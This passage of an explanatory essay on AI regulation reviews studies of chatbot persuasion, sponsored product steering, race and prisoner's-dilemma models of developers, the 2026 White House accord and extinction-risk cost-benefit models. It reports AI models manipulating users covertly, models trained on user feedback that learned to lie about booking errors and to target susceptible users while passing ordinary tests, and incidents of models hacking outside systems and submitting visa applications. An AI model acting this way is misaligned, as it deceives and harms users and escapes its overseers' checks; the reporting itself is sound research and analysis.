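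The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The 81.2 per cent figure compares a machine that has personal data with a person who doesn't, so it combines the effects of the machine and the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error. The new estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a plausible range from a 2.9 per cent fall to a 127.6 per cent rise. The debates are therefore consistent with a large benefit or none. The British experiments had about 85 times as many participants, which was enough to detect the small benefit they found.

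The format may also matter, because personal information might help more when there is little room for evidence. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of the debates, whereas the British participants could have long conversations full of facts. Neither study tested this possibility.

Personalisation can also make persuasion less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, a 2026 paper on donation appeals written by AI, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A developer that guesses wrongly about a customer may therefore have less influence than if it had used a generic message.

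Developers may gain more influence from people's repeated use of a chatbot than from personal data about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them. But personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed, so it might help a developer gather more data.

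None of this rules out Calo's fear that a company could learn exactly when and how to approach each customer. Age and party membership reveal very little about what worries a particular traveller, and no model in these experiments had anything like a year of her messages. The results are evidence against the idea that knowing a few facts about a person gives extraordinary power over her, but the effect of having a long record of what she has confided is still unknown.

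### Choosing a book, choosing a flight

A seller only needs to influence what people buy, not their politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so readers who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

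| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

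The detection score is an average across readers. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did, and only 14.6 per cent of readers reported any bias. Labels made little difference, and the small drop seen with them could have been due to chance.

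The models praised sponsored books and either added warnings to their descriptions of other books or described them flatly and briefly. Making the other books less appealing was more closely linked to the choice of a sponsored book than praise was. A rule against false advertising would not cover much of this, since a dull description of a good book contains no false statement.

A chatbot would probably have a harder time steering a major purchase than it had steering the choice of book in this experiment. When the researchers offered readers a dollar instead of their chosen book, more than 60 per cent took the dollar in every version of the experiment, so most didn't care much which book they got. But the hidden commissions on flights described earlier also rely on choices that matter little to each customer.

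Chatbots will also promote sponsored flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It also found that customers could counter the nudge with a short request for a table, but they have to suspect a problem first. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, which found that users often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising.

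### Eight weeks of quiet politics

Crude political steering is easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users noticed at once. A subtler slant is harder to see because a reader who gets a single answer has nothing to compare it with. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) argues that current models already favour some political positions covertly, for instance by adding caveats to only one side's arguments.

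Biased AI suggestions can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and the suggestions affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. In later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most people who received biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced.

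The most realistic test so far found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it in daily life. After four weeks, they told one version to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinion by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

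Persuasion was difficult mainly because people rarely talked about anything relevant. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is easy to connect with work and money, and after five weeks of steering they began adding economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, 40 per cent of the users they were trying to persuade never saw the argument, and it was usually short when it did appear. Users whose conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

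The steering also made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but the steering would then be easier to catch. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined developer could also train it to persuade.

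The contrast with the bookshop makes sense because a reader who asks for a book recommendation has already raised the subject, wants advice and is about to choose, unlike a voter who asks for help with a spreadsheet. The travel assistant is in the bookseller's position every time it books a trip, so the worry about commercial influence is much better supported than the worry about political influence.

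### Two percentage points of ten million

Small effects can still matter when one company advises many people. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant to help them choose between two candidates, and half would have chosen candidate A anyway. If the assistant raises A's share by 2 percentage points, it changes 200,000 choices. Each switch also takes a vote from B, so A's lead grows by 400,000. About one in 26 of A's voters chose A because of the assistant, and no voter can tell whether they are one of them.

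Outsiders would also struggle to notice this influence. To have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference, a researcher would need about 10,000 people in each of two randomly chosen groups. A developer could run that experiment on a tiny fraction of its users by giving some of them a different version, so it could measure its influence much more easily than outsiders could.

Two points is twice what Velez and colleagues estimated for hidden persuasion, on an issue they had picked because opinions about it should be easy to change. Several other things would reduce the effect in a real election:

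- Rival messages: if 6 million of the voters used an assistant that favoured A and 4 million used one that favoured B, with equal influence per person, the net gain for A would fall from 200,000 to 40,000.
- Fading: if people voted a month after the conversation and the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, between 72,000 and 84,000 of the 200,000 changes would remain.
- Lack of interest: in one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.
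- Distrust: a brief warning that chatbots may be trying to persuade cut their effect on political beliefs by about half, according to Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, who tested 3,208 Americans.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides evidence that distrust makes chatbots less persuasive. After a chatbot argued against their misconceptions, 34.4 per cent of people completely reversed their views. That fell to 22.1 per cent when the researchers first told people that the chatbot was biased against their party. Distrust can therefore also prevent a chatbot from correcting false beliefs.

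Warnings don't always work. They didn't reduce the biased writing assistant's influence, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. They barely helped in the bookshop, perhaps because people find it easier to discount an argument than to notice what a list of options leaves out. The other limits on influence also protect shoppers less, because shoppers often buy before the effect can fade or a competitor can reply.

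### A model that finds the susceptible users

A developer might produce a manipulative assistant without intending to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking software returned an error that only the model could see. Because users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

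In another setting, the model advised people with personal problems. The researchers made 2 per cent of the users susceptible, meaning that they would approve if the model encouraged a harmful desire, such as using drugs. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Such a small minority can shape the result because personal data lets the model identify them. Suppose encouragement wins approval from 2 users in every 100 and loses it from the other 98. A model that has to treat everyone alike will give sensible advice. If it can recognise the two susceptible users, it earns more approval by encouraging only them. In the experiment, the model identified susceptible users from background information, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

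This case involves both worries about AI. The behaviour is misalignment, because the developer wants satisfied customers and has no plan to exploit anyone. But the system harms people by using their personal data, and the developer has little reason to look for a fault because the behaviour raises the satisfaction score it watches.

The users in these experiments were AI models, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The obvious remedies can also fail. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful advice. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about the error but learned to discourage people from booking instead.

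Ordinary tests did not detect the model that targeted 2 per cent of users. It scored about the same as the original model on standard measures of flattery and toxic language, because it behaved well with almost everyone. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could find hidden political persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and watching for changes in its answers. That should work for a slant that every user receives. To find one aimed at a few susceptible people, auditors would need realistic user histories or access to real conversations, and that access would create its own privacy risk.

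## Whether developers would restrain themselves without law

Developers have reasons to avoid causing harm even if Congress passes no new laws, because customers can leave, employees can resign and victims can sue. If these pressures were strong enough, new rules would add costs and have little benefit. Supporters of regulation think the pressures are too weak, for reasons that economists first identified in polluting factories, the used-car market and arms races.

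### Why safety might not pay

An externality, in economics, is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a precaution costs a developer £10 million and prevents £100 million of expected damage, of which only £3 million would fall on the developer. The precaution is worth ten times its price, but the developer loses £7 million by taking it. The developer's share of the damage also tends to shrink as the disaster grows, because its owners are only a few of the billions of people a global catastrophe would hurt.

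In many industries customers correct part of this by paying more for safer products, but they can do so only if they can tell which products are safer. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Someone choosing an AI model can see how well it writes code but not how it behaves when there are no signs that it is being monitored. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for other people's safety. A traveller whose AI assistant got her a cheap fare by lying about her age might not mind, as long as she wasn't caught.

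The threat of damages should make a developer care about harm to outsiders, but only up to the amount it can pay. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. A company worth £1 billion loses the same amount in a £1 billion accident as in a £1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to take extra care to prevent the larger one. The leading developers are worth much more than that. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On paper that would cover hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but most of the valuation is based on guesses about future profits, and investors would probably lower it soon after a catastrophe.

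A developer with scruples might accept all these costs anyway. It would then have to compete with developers that don't.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of this competition in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

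A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 at no risk of losing, because its rival can't catch up even by abandoning safety. If the leader is more careful than that, the rival has to decide whether overtaking is worthwhile. With an enmity of 0.5 and the leader's safety level at 0.8, the rival expects a payoff of 0.4 from letting the leader win. It could get almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning, so it overtakes. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.6, both options are worth 0.3 and the rival gains nothing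 by overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity were 1 in this example, the chance of disaster would be 70 per cent. If the enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could be completely safe, because the rival would rather lose to a careful team than win by being careless.

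Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and information about capabilities can both increase the danger. Two teams that know they are almost level also know that a tiny cut in safety will decide the race, so each undercuts the other until they take hardly any precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains less from a small cut. Disclosure can therefore do harm, though this result applies to disclosing teams' capabilities, not their safety precautions.

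The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety work always slows developers down. In practice, several developers sell competing products, and some safety work makes a product better. But powerful people talk as if the race had one winner. President Trump said in September that there would be no "second place" in the contest between the United States and China, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

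### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler game shows why developers might ask for rules that bind them. Two equal firms each choose to be careful or fast, without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one is fast, it earns 9 and its careful rival earns 1. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 10 per cent if one is fast and 20 per cent if both are. A disaster wipes out both firms' earnings and costs each another 20.

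A lone fast firm has a 90 per cent chance of earning 9 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, so it can expect 8.1 minus 2, or 6.1. The same arithmetic gives the other results:

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 5 | −1.1 |
| Firm is fast | 6.1 | 0 |

Each firm's expected payoff is 1.1 higher if it goes fast, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore go fast and have an expected payoff of zero, although each could have had 5 if both had gone slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers.

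A penalty of more than 1.1 for going fast makes being careful the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a fast firm expects 4.6 against a careful rival and −1.5 against a fast one, so it does better to be careful in both cases. Both firms are then careful, so neither incurs the penalty, and each is better off by 5 than without it. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that would punish it for going fast, as long as the law also applies to its competitors.

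If a disaster cost each firm more than 31 instead of 20, each would do better to be careful even without a penalty. The real damage might be 500, but a firm that has only 20 to lose will ignore the other 480. The firms' choices also depend on how likely they think a disaster is. If both thought the chance was 20 per cent with one fast firm and 40 per cent with two, each would be careful whatever the other did. The trap arises only when the danger is large enough that both firms would be better off if both were careful, but small enough that each still gains by going fast. A frightening incident can therefore make a developer more careful without any change in the law, but a competitor that finds the incident less frightening will still go fast.

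The firms might also escape the trap if they face the same choice every year, because each can threaten to go fast in later years if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 1.1 once and then loses 5 in every later year. The threat works only if the firms can detect cheating and neither expects to win outright. The prospect of recursive self-improvement weakens the threat, because a firm may believe that a few months' lead would become permanent.

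### Calls from inside the industry

If the theory is right, developers should be eager to slow down together but reluctant to do it alone. In 2026, many people who build frontier models said almost exactly that.

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They did not call for a pause, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They argued that no company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

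A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of them withheld their names. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The count later reached 1,324, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked for a way to slow every company's work, though some of them could have slowed their own company's that week.

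One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation six weeks later alarmed Congress. Reuters reported that he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, said publicly that Coxon was "correct". Outsiders can't check most of what the two men have seen. Still, they were describing their own employer, and Anthropic has a better reputation for caution than most of its rivals.

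Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly due to AI systems helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also suggested to him that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

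Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that the industry had to slow down, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the call. Some critics thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic's market position.

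Anthropic committed at once to embedding evaluators, the step that didn't depend on anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. This is progress, because an embedded evaluator can see training methods that no outside tester could. But letting evaluators in doesn't by itself slow a developer down or hand business to a rival, so it is a weak test of whether developers will make sacrifices voluntarily.

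Joint limits on speed are harder. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back output, so it may discourage the restraint that the two firms in the game need. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps OpenAI takes alone, but it leaves open what OpenAI and Anthropic could legally agree to do together.

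### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. The companies promised to set up internal controls on their models, have an internal team monitor safety, hire an independent auditor and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some of them were already taking some of these steps, according to NPR. The accord also said that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

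Amodei called the accord "a start", according to Basu, while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing.

News about OpenAI that week supported both sides. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said on television that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

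The accord gave no deadlines. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force to oversee AI policy. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

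| Promise | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give embedded evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | All six signatories | Due by 31 December |
| Hire an external auditor | All six signatories | Due by 31 December, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Announce a timetable for technical controls | All six signatories | Due by 31 December |
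| Set minimum internal standards for those controls | All six signatories | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Have a board committee review compliance | All six signatories | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Every item in the table is voluntary, and the accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding. The accord's main result more than nine weeks after the signing was a schedule.

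The promises also address only half of the case for regulation. The technical controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the listed commitments concerns what a developer does with users' conversations or whether it earns commissions on the advice it gives.

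Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, but auditors could do a great deal to help the companies catch cheating, and so restrain one another, if their findings reached the other companies or the public. The government might also put pressure on a company that missed a deadline. The fairness of that pressure would depend on the officials applying it, however, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes concern about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI safety staff, whom the White House had asked to report to it informally.

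### Restraint without a new law

Developers have sometimes slowed down alone, so the two-firm game can't fully explain their behavior. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of Astra, its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns, and a month later it held back another model. It also delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". No federal law required any of this. Developers also began writing safety frameworks in 2023, two years before California made them compulsory.

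Amodei attributes such behaviour to reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses recruitment to spread good practices. When candidates accept a job because of something responsible Anthropic does, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the game, a reputation for caution worth more than 1.1 to a firm would work as well as a fine.

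Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but suspects that some candidates give whatever answer they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay among the leading developers to have this influence, which pushes everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits this tension. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he also accepts that competition creates a real race to the bottom.

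Restraint has been least reliable when a rival was about to take advantage of it. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That policy is reasonable for one company, but the same reasoning leads both firms in the game to go fast.

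The timing of the promises made in 2026 makes them hard to interpret. The Senate talks were under way for most of September, and OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. A company that expects a law has good reason to behave well beforehand, either to shape the law or to show that it isn't needed. So the autumn's restraint is weak evidence of how developers would behave if Congress ruled out legislation for good. Developers can be expected to take precautions that require little sacrifice or that a frightened public demands. It is much more doubtful that they would give up a lead to a competitor, and many of their own employees evidently don't want to rely on it.

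Insurance can sometimes do a regulator's job. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors into their customers' factories because every explosion they prevented saved them a claim. An insurer that covered AI developers might likewise require better sandboxes or charge more to companies without them. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and nobody has such a record for frontier models. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had instead asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Even a willing insurer would cap its cover far below the cost of a catastrophe.

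Lawsuits are a stronger argument against new legislation. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, every developer will have to assume that a careless test can end in court. A penalty under an existing law changes developers' incentives as much as one under a new statute.

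The size and likelihood of the penalty both matter. If a lawsuit would cost a fast firm 4 and had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, it would lower the firm's expected payoff by 1, which is not quite enough to make it choose to be careful. A one-in-three chance would lower the payoff by about 1.3, which is enough. California's case could raise or lower developers' estimates, depending on how it ends. Like other existing law, though, it does little about hidden harms, and the state filed it four months after an attack that OpenAI had already disclosed.

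Amodei, whose own company has had similar incidents, says liability alone cannot ensure safety. He wants regulation as well, and he says that obeying it should not protect a developer from being sued. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, thinks he is right on both points.

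## Weighing a possible catastrophe against the benefits

Even rules that made AI safer might do more harm than good. The fees for auditors and lawyers would be small compared with whatever benefits AI would have brought sooner without the rules. Weighing those lost benefits against a disaster that has never happened requires some strong assumptions.

### Present benefits and future ones

Some of AI's benefits are already measurable. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. According to the full results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening. The rate of false alarms was the same, and AI reduced the number of readings by radiologists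 by 44 per cent.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025 and has reported accuracy gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The evidence on new drugs is thinner. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients with a fatal lung disease, those who took the highest dose of a drug designed with AI gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Drugs with such promising results in small trials often fail in large ones.

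None of these systems is a frontier model. The mammogram reader does one job, and neither California's law nor the bills before Congress would delay it. Frontier rules mostly put at risk benefits that nobody has yet measured, such as much faster economic growth or cures for the diseases of old age. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same world where it can transform living standards. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be capable enough to cause a catastrophe should therefore expect smaller benefits from it too.

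### A single gamble

Suppose the world has one chance to choose between using a powerful AI and never using it. If the world uses it, the AI will kill everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise it will make everyone much richer forever.

Comparing wealth with survival requires an exchange rate. American policymakers typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption when Jones wrote was about $40,000 a year, so he values a year of life at roughly six times a year's consumption. Call this number *v*, and let *g* be the amount that AI would add to the value of each year by making people richer. If death counts as zero, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*)(*v* + *g*) a year and refusing it is worth *v*. Accepting is right if

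*p* < *g* / (*v* + *g*).

*g* depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. One common assumption is that value rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. A tenfold rise then gives a *g* of 2.30, and the highest acceptable risk is 2.30 divided by 8.30, or 28 per cent. Another common assumption is a "relative risk aversion" of 2, which means that each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A tenfold rise then gives a *g* of 0.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 13 per cent.

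| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic value | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

The bottom row shows how much the acceptable risk depends on what we assume about the value of consumption. If that value grows logarithmically, unlimited riches justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer to assume that the value has a ceiling, in which case it hardly matters whether AI makes people ten times or a million times richer.

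The acceptable risk also depends on how rich the person choosing is. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a risk of up to 26 per cent for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 or 7 per cent. Poor people have more to gain from getting richer, so a rule that suits a rich country may require a poor one to give up more than it would choose to.

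### What Jones found

Jones's own calculations more realistically assume that the economy grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, so people who refuse the gamble still get richer. In his main model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction and then raises growth to 10 per cent a year if humanity survives. He also considers an AI that brings unlimited consumption at once, and one that halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

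| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does, except on the near-logarithmic view. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but a healthy year at 90 may be worth as much as one at 40. Extinction and disease both take away years of life, so fewer deaths from disease can directly offset a risk of extinction.

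In another of Jones's models, the danger continues for as long as people use AI to speed up growth. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and value is logarithmic, people should carry on for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never start. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer. Jones says he made up these yearly risks, and he offers the results to show which assumptions matter, not as advice.

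The best-known survey of AI researchers, with more than 2,500 respondents, found median estimates of existential risk of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In that range, Jones's different assumptions lead to different conclusions about whether to accept the risk. A planner with a risk aversion of 2 would not accept a 10 per cent risk for any amount of money alone, but would accept it if AI also doubled life expectancy.

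### The price of a year's delay

Few proposed rules would make the world give up AI permanently. Testing, licensing and pacing mostly delay it, so the practical question is how much safety a delay must add to be worthwhile. The logarithmic case with a tenfold rise in consumption gives a rough estimate. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and people discount the future by 2 per cent a year, so that a benefit next year counts for 2 per cent less than the same benefit now.

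1. After a successful launch, each year is worth 8.30. An endless run of such years, discounted at 2 per cent, is worth 50 times as much, or 415.1.
2. The 10 per cent risk reduces this to 373.62, which is the value of launching now.
3. Waiting gives people one more year of present life, worth 5.94, and then the same gamble. The gamble is worth 2 per cent less because it comes a year later, or 366.22. The total is 372.16.
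4. A year's delay that does nothing for safety therefore costs 1.46.
5. Each percentage point that the delay takes off the risk is worth 4.07, which is a hundredth of 415.1 less 2 per cent.
6. Dividing 1.46 by 4.07 gives 0.36.

A one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to about 9.64 per cent or lower. Such a small reduction is enough because the delay postpones the benefits by a year, while extinction would eliminate them permanently.

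The cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay depends on the starting risk. At 20 per cent, a cut of 0.16 percentage points is enough, because the gamble is hardly worth taking at that level. At 1 per cent, the delay must remove 0.54 points, more than half of the risk. People who think catastrophe very unlikely can therefore oppose even a short delay without being callous. With a risk aversion of 2 and a 10 per cent risk, a cut of only 0.06 points would justify the delay. These calculations do not show that any particular rule would achieve the cut.

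### People who would die while waiting

The calculation so far treats AI only as a source of wealth. It leaves out the strongest argument for speed, which is that AI could save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

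About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. In a world of 8.3 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 83 million deaths. If a successful superintelligence would prevent half of ordinary deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 31 million more deaths. To make up for them, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points more, which raises the reduction needed in the earlier example from 0.36 points to about 0.7.

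Bostrom goes much further because he supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The average living person has about 40 years left. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it increases people's expected lifespan as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

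The 97 per cent figure is the level of risk at which average lifespan stops rising, and Bostrom doesn't present it as a risk that anyone should take. It also depends on counting a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as a year in the 2030s. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the same calculation gives a limit of about 44 per cent.

The rest of his paper assumes people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The table gives some of his results for the best delay before launch, without discounting. The safety progress in the left column is relative, so 10 per cent a year cuts a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent in the first year.

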